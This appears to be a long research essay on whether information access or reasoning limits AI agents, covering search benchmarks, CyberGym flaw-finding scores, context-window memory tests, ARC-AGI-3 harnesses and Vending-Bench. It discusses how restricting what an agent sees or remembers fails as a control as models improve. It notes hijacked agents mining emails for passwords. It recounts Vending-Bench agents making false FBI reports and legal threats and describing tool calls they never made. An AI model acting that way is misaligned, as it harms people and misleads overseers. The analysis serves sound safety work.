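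The tool for opening whole documents fits the lower half of that pattern. It raised GPT-4.1's score by 8.2 points and Qwen3-32B's by 1.3, though Qwen3-32B used it only about once in every four questions. Qwen3-32B could understand documents when it was given them. It scored 83.3% in the oracle test, even though the documents for 50 of the 830 questions didn't fit into its context window. The gap between the two models shrank from 25 points when they searched with the better engine to 10 points when they received the right documents.

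*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study on the same library, found that replacing the agents' search engine with ordinary command-line tools helped the weaker model more. These tools find exact words in the raw files and show the lines around them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 69.0% to 80.0% over all 830 questions. The score of GPT-5.4 nano, a small and cheap model, rose from 45% to 73% on a sample of 100.

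The two models are hard to compare directly because Sonnet ran at medium effort and nano at high effort, they ran inside different agent programs, and Sonnet had less room to improve. Nano also made twice as many tool calls with the new tools as with the search engine. A restricted version, in which nano could only match text and read files, controls for the number of calls. It used about as many as the search-engine version, cost less per question, and still reached 61%.

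With the better tools, nano came across an average of 28% of the documents that contain the answer, compared with 57% with the search engine. But it could look closely at the relevant lines in each document and then check a guess against the text. Sonnet's results also suggest that the better tools helped in ways other than finding more evidence. Sonnet got 176 questions right with the better tools and wrong with the search engine. In 59 of these, the search engine had already returned every document containing the answer, although possibly only as a short extract.

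These tools work less well as the library grows. When Li and colleagues doubled it to 200,000 documents by adding unrelated pages, Sonnet's accuracy on a sample of 100 questions fell by 13.6 points and its tool calls rose from about 39 to 87 per question. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was down to 37.5%. A capable model with good tools can select documents without the oracle in a library of moderate size, but the work needed to find the first useful document increases steeply as the library grows.

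### Clues about software flaws

The documents in BrowseComp-Plus contain facts that an agent has to look up. In software security, the agent often already has the information, and the difficulty is working out what it implies. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects. OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service, had found the flaws, and the projects' developers had repaired them. The agent receives a program's source code from before the repair and has to trigger the flaw with an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one.

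The test has four levels of information. At Level 0 the agent has only the source code, typically about 390,000 lines. Level 1 adds a description of the flaw, with a median length of 24 words. Level 2 adds a record of where in the code the program crashed, and Level 3 adds the developers' repair and the repaired code.

GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of the flaws at Level 0 and 9.4% at Level 1. Wang and colleagues report that the additions at Levels 2 and 3 greatly raised the success rate again. Part of the first increase comes from how the test is scored, because an agent with no description may find a real flaw other than the target, which counts as a failure. The Level 1 description also saves work, since it usually identifies the part of the program that contains the flaw.

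Extra information saved the agents some searching, but it also caused some confusion. GPT-4.1 ran about 30 simple file searches per task at Level 1 and 22 at Level 2, where it knew the location of the crash. At Level 3, searches rose again to 27, and failed searches rose from about 6 to 10. The agent now had two copies of a large codebase to look through. Success still improved at that level, so the repair must have helped more than it confused the agent.

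Extra reasoning made a similar difference. On a sample of 300 Level 1 tasks, GPT-5 succeeded on 7.7% with minimal reasoning effort and 22.0% with high effort. That multiplies the success rate by 2.9, while the description had multiplied GPT-4.1's by 2.7. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the two figures come from different models and sets of tasks, and Wang and colleagues did not vary effort and information together.

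Other models gained only modestly from a thinking mode. However, the Claude models in that comparison were limited to 2,048 thinking tokens and could use them only after a user message, not after each tool result. This looks more like a weak test of reasoning than evidence that reasoning doesn't help.

Wang and colleagues then used the Level 0 setting to look for unknown flaws in current versions of 431 projects. GPT-4.1 found 7 and GPT-5 at high effort found 22, with 4 in common. Both models had the same code and no clues, so the difference comes from ability and effort together. A good enough analyst could write the description of a flaw after reading the code, whereas no amount of thinking could have supplied the hotel cap in the travel policy. This case resembles the encrypted message of the previous section, except that here extracting the information is feasible.

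### The same clues, later models

Level 1 has not changed since 2025. The agent still gets the old code and a description of about 24 words. Scores have changed a great deal:

| Model | Level 1 success |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% |
| GPT-5, high effort (300 tasks) | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% |

The last three figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) and are for one attempt per task. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst, dates the test's launch to June 2025 and the 83.1% score to April 2026, and mentions several companies that now claim more than 90%. In under a year, the best published score at a fixed level of information rose from about 20% to above 80%. A result like this would favour intelligence over breadth as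 the limit on danger, since a skill with obvious harmful uses grew while the information the agents received stayed the same.

It is less clear how much of that growth came from reasoning, because other things changed along with the models. Wang and colleagues stopped each run after 100 steps and limited the length of each reply. When they compared agent programs, they aimed for an average cost of about $2 per task. The CyberGym part of Anthropic's system card gives no such limits. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) notes that Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview tests on its own agent software. Later models may also have learned more about these flaws in training, since all of them were public by April 2025. Wang and colleagues found no sign that this mattered for the 2025 models, whose success rates did not differ significantly between flaws disclosed before and after their training data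 ended, but that check does not cover models trained later.

Even a single model's reported score can change. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. The research group Epoch AI used 74% for the same model in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), following a correction in a later system card. That difference of about seven points is larger than the one between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

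In a 2025 study, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four agent programs. The programs had similar success rates but solved different tasks, so 18.4% of the flaws were solved by at least one program, almost double the rate of the best single program. Several varied attempts might therefore double a score without a change of model. Longer runs would probably have added less, because most of Claude Sonnet 4's successes came well before the 100-step limit, and nearly half of its runs reached the last 20 steps and failed. Even triple GPT-4.1's score would be far below 80%, so most of the growth seems to come from better models, including their ability to make use of a longer run.

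High scores on CyberGym are no longer informative. Epoch AI judged about 5% of the descriptions too vague to identify the flaw and considers the test essentially saturated. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 had dropped the test for the same reason.

Models differ more on tests without clues. Anthropic's June system card also reports an internal test in which the model gets a starting point in a program but no hint about any flaw. Mythos 5 caused a crash in 80.0% of the programs and Opus 4.8 in 61.5%, a gap of 18.5 points. With CyberGym's descriptions, the gap between the same two models was 5.7 points. This would be expected if a good description helped weaker models more than strong ones. But the two tests score success differently, and scores on a nearly saturated test are close together whatever information the models get.

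By September, the gap between the models had also closed on the test without clues. Mythos 5.1 caused a crash in 78.7% of trials, Mythos 5 in 80.0% and Claude Opus 5 in 79.4%. The models still differed on the harder task of turning a flaw into full control of the program, which Mythos 5.1 managed on 17 targets, Mythos 5 on 13 and Opus 5 on 4. Ability can evidently stop affecting results at one step of a task while still limiting them at the next.

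An outside evaluator found a larger difference on open-ended work. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws, where the model gets an objective but no suggested route. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 tasks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. On narrower, well-defined tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, Sol already averaged 85% and Astra reached 100%. Neither model solved any open-ended task in the hardest of the four difficulty groups, so a better model had not yet made up for the lack of clues on well-defended systems.

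Real-world discoveries are harder to interpret, because spending rose at the same time as ability. Epoch AI found that serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations were 262% above the 2025 baseline in May 2026, the month after Mythos Preview appeared. But Anthropic's programme for using the model defensively came with up to $100 million in credits, and Epoch AI notes that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. AISLE, a security startup, claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. But recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large codebase, just as GPT-4.1 could answer most questions once someone had picked out the documents.

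### When the two add, substitute or multiply

A simple model accounts for much of this. An agent that depends on evidence has to find it and then use it, so

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \text{share of evidence found} \times \text{accuracy with all the evidence}.$$

For GPT-4.1 in BrowseComp-Plus, the second factor is 93.5%. With the keyword engine, it found 16.4% of the evidence, so the formula predicts 15.4% accuracy, and it scored 14.6%. With the better engine, it found 36.9%, so the formula predicts 34.5%, and it scored 35.4%. The fit is partly luck, since finding a third of the documents for every question isn't the same as finding all of them for a third of the questions. The formula also underestimates the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, which answered some questions without finding the evidence.

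With the same keyword search engine, Qwen3-32B found 7.8% of the evidence and GPT-4.1 found 36.9%, almost five times as much. Given all the evidence, they scored 83% and 93%. The two models differed far more in how much evidence they found than in how well they used it. They were limited mainly by the information they held, which supports the view that breadth is the limit. But both searched the same library, so GPT-4.1 found more because it was the better model. GPT-5, with the same search engine and no more access than GPT-4.1, found 61.7% of the evidence and answered 55.9% of the questions correctly.

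Information and reasoning make each other more useful when each does something the other can't. A tool for opening documents helps little if the model rarely uses it, and even a brilliant model can't learn about the payroll from temperature readings. MLS-Bench, the test of machine-learning research in the first section, is another example, since the stronger models gained more from the extra material.

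Extra information and extra reasoning substitute for each other when the agent could have worked out the information, or looked it up, using what it already had. For example, an agent that can read some code could find a flaw in it by reasoning instead of being given a description of the flaw. An agent could also run twenty searches with a bad search engine instead of being given a good one.

The effects of extra information and extra reasoning tend to add in intermediate cases, where both help collect the same evidence and partly duplicate each other's work. With gpt-oss-120B, the better search engine increased the evidence found by 14 points at low effort and 17 points at high effort, although the high-effort agent ran about nine times as many searches. Many of those searches presumably returned documents it had already seen. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* reports a similar pattern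 with different models, where engineered context reduced defects by 46 to 49 points at all three levels of ability.

When an owner restricts what an agent can see, each model upgrade will weaken that protection if the agent could infer the withheld information from the files it still has or find it with enough searching, as happened with the flaws in CyberGym. A better model won't help obtain a password or figure that nothing within the agent's reach reveals, unless the agent can get someone to hand it over.

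## How much of its surroundings can an agent keep in mind?

The searching agents in the previous section differed more in how much evidence they found than in how well they used it. On a long job, an agent also has to keep its findings available for later decisions, and a large context window doesn't guarantee that it will. The limit on how much an agent can keep available is sometimes severe, but better models and better agent software have both been raising it quickly, so it is a poor safeguard.

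### Why a large window is not a large memory

To produce each new token, a language model weighs all the tokens already in its window. This operation, called attention, gives each token i a relevance score s_i and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The total attention weight is fixed, so every extra token takes some from the others. Suppose one token carries the €180 hotel cap from the travel policy and scores 10 points higher than every other token. It gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 other tokens, 18% among 100,000, and 2% among a million. This arithmetic shows why long contexts are hard, but it doesn't predict how well a given model will handle them, because real models run many attention operations at once and in sequence, and training can teach them to score the right token much higher.

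Text that resembles the target distracts a model more than random filler does. If the context window also holds ten outdated versions of the policy, and the cap in each scores as high as the current one, the current cap gets at most an eleventh of the attention weight, however short the documents are.

The position of information in a model's input also affects how well the model uses it. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues gave models a question and a stack of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. With 20 documents, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered about 76% of questions correctly when the right document came first, 63% when it came last and 54% when it was in the middle. It answered 56% correctly with no documents at all, so having the answer in the middle of the stack did not improve its accuracy.

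### Windows and scores in late 2026

The leading developers now offer context windows of about a million tokens. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of that size, as does Google's model, according to *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*, a profile by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's strongest public model has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in the software directory TrustList.

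Filling such a window is expensive. TrustList gives a price of $8 per million input tokens, which doubles for the whole request once the input passes 272,000 tokens. A single request with 922,000 input tokens costs about $14.75 before the model writes anything. An agent rereads its context at every step, so a hundred steps would cost nearly $1,500. Stored ("cached") input costs a twentieth as much, which would cut the total to roughly $75, but operators still have a reason to keep contexts short.

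A product may also give its users less context than the model can handle. In *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to*, Simons (2026) reported complaints that Google's Gemini chat app lost track of conversations well before the million tokens Google advertises to subscribers.

Recall within the context window has improved a great deal. In OpenAI's MRCR test, a model receives a very long conversation that includes eight nearly identical requests, for example for poems on the same subject, and must reproduce the answer to one of them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% at a million tokens in early 2026, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%, according to Aigazine's news item *Claude Opus 4.6 crushes long-context tests with 91.9% score*. By September, OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 96.3% for that model on conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens,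 up from 73.8% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 100% on conversations half as long.

Finding a passage is easier for a model than working through many linked ones, which is closer to what an agent does. The GraphWalks test puts a long list of connections between points in a network into the context window. One version asks which points lead directly to a given point, and another asks the model to trace outward from a starting point over several steps. Agentpedia, a guide that takes its figures from Anthropic's June 2026 system card, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 on the direct question at a million tokens. On the tracing question, its score fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1.

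### LOCA-bench

In these tests the model receives all the text at once. An agent builds up its context through its own tool calls, and what it reads early on affects what it looks for later. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) measures how well agents perform as that context grows. It takes 15 office and data tasks from an earlier test, Toolathlon, and uses local imitations of services such as email, Google Calendar, an online shop and Canvas (a website universities use to run courses). In one task, the agent has to collect the dates of a student's final exams from Canvas announcements and emails and enter them in a spreadsheet.

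A program then generates each environment at a chosen size. It can add courses, exams, announcements, irrelevant emails and awkward exceptions, such as a course without an exam, while the instructions to the agent stay the same. To measure the size, Zeng and colleagues ran a script that made all the tool calls an agent would need and counted the tokens in the results. They used seven sizes between 8,000 and 256,000 tokens, with five random versions of each task, for 75 runs per size. A second script checked the final files and databases, and an agent passed only if everything was correct.

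The table shows each model's pass rate (percentage of runs) at five of the seven sizes and its context window in thousands of tokens.

| Model | Window | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 400K | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
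| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 130K | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260K | 74.7 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

Success in a small environment did not reliably predict success in a large one. Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, slightly outperformed GPT-5.2 in environments of 8,000 tokens, but at 128,000 tokens GPT-5.2 succeeded almost five times as often. Claude Opus 4.5 was far ahead in small environments but behind GPT-5.2 at 128,000 tokens.

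Some of this decline occurred because the largest environments didn't fit into some models' context windows, which has nothing to do with how well the models use a long context. When a run outgrew the window, the software dropped the oldest text, and the agent had to fetch it again or do without. An environment of 256,000 tokens is larger than the windows of Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Even in environments of 128,000 tokens, Claude's runs averaged 433,000 tokens, more than twice its window, because an agent's reasoning and repeated calls also take up space.

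Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 provide cleaner evidence. At 128,000 tokens, their runs averaged 101,000 and 141,000 tokens respectively, well within their context windows. Yet Gemini's success rate had already dropped by two thirds and GPT-5.2's by nearly half, and lost text can't explain most of the decline.

Zeng and colleagues' design leaves a second complication, because a larger environment can mean more work as well as more reading. A student with more courses has more exams, for example, and one wrong cell fails the run. An agent that handles each item correctly 99% of the time will complete a list of 10 items without error in 90% of runs, but a list of 100 items in only 37%. So even an agent whose accuracy per item stayed constant would have done worse as the environments grew. The experiment shows that agents become unreliable in large environments, and context rot is probably a large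 part of the reason, but its exact share is unknown.

### How agents fail as the context grows

Zeng and colleagues read through the runs and describe four kinds of failure that they rarely saw in short contexts.

- **Weaker reasoning across sources.** In the exam task, an agent used the Canvas announcements but ignored the exams listed in emails, and never opened the page that would have told it which exam belonged to which course.
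- **Forgotten instructions.** The task told an agent to keep the column names of an existing file. It didn't open the file and made up its own names.
- **Stopping too early.** An agent had to list all products in a shop that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100, found no match and concluded that there was none, although the shop had more than 200 products.
- **Altered facts.** An agent correctly read a machine's vibration level as 1.61 and later wrote it down as 2.46.

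The early stopping also appears in the totals. As environments grew, the agents at first made more tool calls and read more, but beyond about 96,000 tokens their reading levelled off while the environments kept growing. Models that retrieved more text tended to succeed more often. So an agent with a long context makes poorer use of the text it holds and also stops adding to it, even when its permissions and context window would allow more.

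Some of the four failures make an agent less dangerous, and others make it more dangerous. An agent that gives up after the first 100 records would steal less data, but one that forgets an instruction may forget that it was told not to delete anything.

Newer models still sometimes stop before the work is done. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes a section for developers who run into this problem. The guide doesn't attribute it to long contexts, and a model can stop early for other reasons.

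### Managing what stays in the window

Engineers have other ways to manage a context besides compaction and memory files, in which the agent keeps its own notes. The simplest is to delete old tool results, or the model's old reasoning, once the context passes a set length. Another is to delete nothing but tell the model after each tool call how much space it has left.

The most effective method in LOCA-bench was programmatic tool calling, which lets the model process data in code. Normally, an agent looking for products with low stock calls the shop's tool repeatedly and reads each page of 100 products. With programmatic tool calling, the agent writes a short script that fetches every page, compares each stock level with the threshold and prints only the products below it, so the full catalogue never enters the context.

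Zeng and colleagues tested these methods at 128,000 tokens, with the following success rates in percent.

| Method | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 21.3 | 10.7 |
| Deleting old tool results | 40.0 | 24.0 | 12.0 |
| Deleting old reasoning | 37.3 | 28.0 | 12.0 |
| Compaction | 36.0 | 24.0 | 13.3 |
| Reporting the space left | 41.3 | 33.3 | 4.0 |
| Memory files | 44.0 | 30.7 | 8.0 |
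| Processing data in code | 49.3 | 30.7 | 24.0 |

With 75 runs per cell, each run counts for 1.3 percentage points, so differences of a few points could easily be chance. Even GPT-5.2's rise from 38.7% to 49.3% with code processing is only eight more successes. But code processing helped all four models, which makes luck a much less likely explanation. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, went from 34.0% to 40.0% with Zeng and colleagues' version and to 49.3% with Anthropic's own.

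The poor results for deletion and compaction with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash are only weak evidence against these methods. They took effect only when a context reached 200,000 tokens, and the average run without them was shorter than that, so most runs presumably ended before the methods could do anything. DeepSeek-V3.2 is a fairer test, because its threshold was 100,000 tokens and its runs averaged 191,000. Compaction let it continue for an average of almost 1.5 million tokens, more than eleven times its context window, but raised its success rate by only 2.6 percentage points. Apparently the agent didn't retain enough of what it had learned to finish the task.

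None of the methods came close to restoring performance to its level in a small environment. GPT-5.2 had lost 33 points between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, and its best method recovered about a third of that. DeepSeek-V3.2's best method recovered a fifth of its loss.

Code processing also lets an agent act on more data than its context window can hold. With it, GPT-5.2 did better while holding less text, as its runs averaged 102,000 tokens instead of 141,000. The script had read the whole catalogue for it. In the terms of the Touchette-Lloyd bound, an agent's actions can depend on a database of any size as long as some program condenses it into the few bits that matter for the decision. The window still limits how much the model can consider at once. But a hijacked agent that can run code could search ten million emails for passwords while holding only the matches.

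That only works if the model can specify in advance what the code should look for. A check for "stock below 20" is easy to program, but some model has to read the text to find "anything that suggests the company is about to be sold."

### Dividing the reading among several contexts

When a model has to read more text than fits in its context window, it can split the work. In a folding method, the agent opens a separate branch for a subtask, then removes the branch from its context when the subtask is done and keeps only the result. In a recursive method, the model calls fresh copies of itself, each with its own window, and may let them make further calls. Sub-agents are the common commercial form of this.

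Suppose the office assistant has to check 3 million tokens of contracts for unusual termination clauses. It could give 30 sub-agents 100,000 tokens each and ask each one for a report of at most 500 tokens. The assistant then reads at most 15,000 tokens instead of 3 million, and no agent has to work with a very full context window.

Dividing the reading among sub-agents extends an agent's breadth much more for searches and tallies than for inferences that depend on combining facts. In the first section's example, the law firm's invoice, the executives' flights and the hiring freeze together revealed the company's sale. If a different sub-agent read each of these, each would see something unremarkable and have no reason to report it. Someone would have to suspect the sale already to ask the right question.

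The main agent also has to delegate well, which models could fail to do in early 2026. When Zeng and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 inside Anthropic's own agent software, which offers sub-agents and compaction, its success rate at 128,000 tokens fell from 34.0% to 26.7%. In the Canvas tasks, the model launched many sub-agents to collect quizzes and assignments but didn't give them the tools to do so. They returned nothing useful, and the main agent started again with a context full of failed attempts and eventually invented some of the details.

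Simpler forms of folding have done better. *Lost in the Maze*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, traces most failures of web-search agents on long tasks to context. The agents pile up noisy text, run out of room or tool calls, or stop early. The paper's system, SLIM, shows the agent search results first, lets it choose which pages to open, and summarises the whole run at intervals. With OpenAI's o3 model, SLIM answered 56% of the questions in BrowseComp, the web-search test from the previous section, 8 points more than the best open-source alternative and with only a quarter to a sixth as many tool calls. With GLM-4.7 Flash, a small Chinese model, it beat the next best system by 10 points at a third of the cost. Part of the gain may come from the cleaner search tools rather than the summaries, but both keep useless text out of the window.

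Newer systems also try to avoid losing detail in summaries. OpenAI notes that each compaction can leave out why an attempted repair failed or how a component behaves, and a summary can drop a safety instruction in the same way. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, GPT-6 Astra can therefore keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows for details the notes left out. An agent with this feature can recover what it has read, provided it realises there is something to look up.

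### One model, two memories

The largest measured effect of the information an agent keeps in mind comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games the ARC Prize Foundation designed to test how well AI learns in unfamiliar surroundings. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with humans.

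GPT-6 Astra's reported score on these games is 63% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the program that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that both harnesses provide all the information needed to solve each game, but they differ in what the model retains. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. With the Provider Adapter, which shows it no more of the game and gives it no new moves, it also keeps its private reasoning from earlier turns, and compaction handles long histories.

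ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |

This comes close to the four-condition experiment the previous section called for, with memory in place of search quality. Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points when the model forgot most of its past and less than 1 point when it remembered. Scores with memory were near 100%, which left little room for improvement, so the small gain doesn't prove that effort is useless to an agent with a good memory. But an agent that remembered and did no extended reasoning scored 34 points higher than one that forgot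 and reasoned as hard as it could. In these games, thinking harder was a poor and expensive substitute for remembering. At maximum effort, the Standard runs cost about $26,000 and the adapter runs about $17,000.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how forgetting affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, and had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted the history instead of dropping the oldest moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Sol also used a sixth of the output tokens and thought for less time before each move.

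OpenAI had an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra confirm that the effect is large. A more serious reservation is that some of the loss under the Standard harness may come from putting a model in conditions it wasn't trained for, rather than from the missing information itself, because OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view. The adapter still added 61.5 points when Astra ran with no reasoning effort, which suggests that this mismatch isn't the main factor, since a model in that setting should have little private reasoning to lose.

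Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar jump for Claude Opus 5, from an official score of 30.16% to nearly 100% with the company's own harness. This result adds little to ARC Prize's comparison because the company is advertising its product and a harness can help in ways unrelated to memory.

Compaction had a much larger effect in these games than in LOCA-bench, even though it was only one of two changes. The models were newer, but the tasks also differ in what an agent has to remember. A game's few rules fit into a short summary without loss, whereas a summary of a shop's 200 products or a term's exam dates has to leave out some of the exact details. An attacker could likewise summarize how a company's approval process works. A summary of thousands of stolen records would lose details, but the attacker can write the records to a file.

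### Stronger models need less help

Better models get more out of a limited memory. In LOCA-bench, giving agents memory files and telling them how much space remained raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash but lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's, presumably because an agent has to judge what to write down and when to look it up. Astra is very good at this. According to ARC Prize, it invented a compact notation for each game, in which one short line could record either a level, the rotation of a part and the lengths of several mechanisms, or a sequence of planned moves. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but none as precise or as dense.

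Under the official harness, which discarded most of the models' thinking, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and Astra, the next model, scored 62.7%. Astra scored higher with this poor memory than Sol had with good memory, although the sets of games were different. An owner who had relied on forgetfulness to keep an agent weak would have lost most of that protection by upgrading from Sol to Astra.

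This evidence only partly supports the view that breadth limits an agent more than intelligence does. The amount of information an agent can hold can clearly be the binding limit, since Astra showed less than two-thirds of its ability in the Standard harness. But intelligence loosens this limit, because a more intelligent agent writes denser notes and better scripts and recalls more from a full window. Software loosens it too, and OpenAI tripled a score with only two settings.

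The evidence is weaker for large, messy workplaces than for puzzle games. LOCA-bench's published results cover 2025 models, and the best methods recovered at most a third of what those models had lost. Astra's near-perfect recall in MRCR doesn't guarantee that it would finish the exam task at 256,000 tokens. Mythos 5's results on GraphWalks suggest that connecting many scattered facts remains harder than finding one. An agent that has to keep thousands of interdependent details in mind may stay unreliable for some time.

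An unreliable agent can still be dangerous. One that succeeds in 15% of runs has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and a hijacker may need only one success. Context rot also makes the agent more likely to lose track of its owner's instructions, along with everything else in its context. Engineers are working to enlarge context windows and reduce forgetting, so an owner who wants a lasting limit on breadth has to restrict what the agent has permission to reach.

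## What do failures on long tasks show about the binding limit?

If memory limits agents on long tasks, their failures should begin when the memory fills up or loses something important, and more memory should postpone them. If reasoning is the limit, agents should fail even when the relevant facts are still in memory. Researchers have read thousands of failed runs to find out which happens, but their answers depend a good deal on how they sort the failures. In one very common failure, which fits neither description well, the agent forms a false belief about its surroundings and bases later steps on it without checking it.

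### A late delivery

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a long job that is easy at every step. The agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day to run. It looks up wholesalers and orders goods by email. A second agent, standing in for a human helper, fills the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and typically uses about 25 million tokens. At each message the agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can keep notes of any length in three databases.

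Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory. The one person who tried the job worked for five hours and finished with $844. But Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, and every model had runs that collapsed.

The collapse usually began the same way. A supplier confirmed an order by email and gave an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told its helper to restock the machine. The helper reported an error because the goods wouldn't arrive until later that day. The agent then treated the error as a crisis and tried to solve a problem that didn't exist, whereas a person would have waited for the email announcing the delivery or checked the storeroom again that evening.

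In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent searched for a support team that the simulation didn't contain, then announced that it was closing the business. When the simulation kept charging the $2 fee, the agent reported a financial crime to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, and sent the supplier daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. OpenAI's o3-mini began describing its tool calls in prose instead of making them, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Agents rarely recovered. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed, but more than 800 messages later it noticed that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to restock. It then filled the machine and made some sales.

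This failure is hard to attribute to memory, because the agent had the confirmation email and had read it correctly. It did not know whether the goods were in the storeroom, and a single tool call at the right time would have supplied that fact. It lacked the information only because it had drawn a bad inference and saw no reason to look, so a larger context window would not have helped.

Backlund and Petersson also tested the memory explanation by comparing, for nine models, the average day sales stopped with the average day the 30,000-token memory filled up. The correlation was only 0.167, and they concluded that a growing context could not by itself explain the collapses.

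That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling after 25 days although its memory would have taken 111 days to fill. Without that model, the correlation across the other eight is 0.81. This doesn't confirm the memory explanation either, because an agent that uses many messages per simulated day will both fill its memory and stop selling in fewer days. But forgetting may still have played a part, since seven of the nine models stopped selling after their memory had filled, which is when old messages start to drop out. Context rot is a less likely cause, because a context of 30,000 tokens took up less than a third of even the smallest window among these models, and Sonnet went on selling for an average of 51 days after its context had stopped growing.

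In a separate test, Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with larger memories did worse. Each setting had only five runs, and two good runs produced most of the success in the standard setting, so the ranking could easily be luck. The result also conflicts with GPT-6 Astra's huge gain from better memory in the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. Extra memory may help only a model that can pick out what matters in it. Even Sonnet never reread the long summaries it wrote for itself every day.

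### Agents that keep the business running

Andon Labs, the company behind the test, has replaced it with a harder one. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a short description of the new version, some suppliers now try to exploit the agent, customers demand refunds, and deliveries arrive late or not at all. Late deliveries started many of the collapses in 2025. The agent runs the business for a simulated year and is scored on the money it has at the end.

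The average balances below are as of September 2026 and come from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard and its post *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The last column compares them with the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn in a year.

| Model | Final balance | Share of human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
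| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

All of these models started with $500, so they must have kept trading for much of the year, but they still fail to earn most of the money available. An agent that no longer loses track of a long task can evidently still be a mediocre business manager.

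More thinking per decision doesn't seem to close that gap. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 earned roughly the same at every reasoning-effort setting, and always much less than Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better at "high" effort than at "max". Neither comparison varied the agent's memory or information, so the results are evidence against effort being the limit, but they don't show what the limit is.

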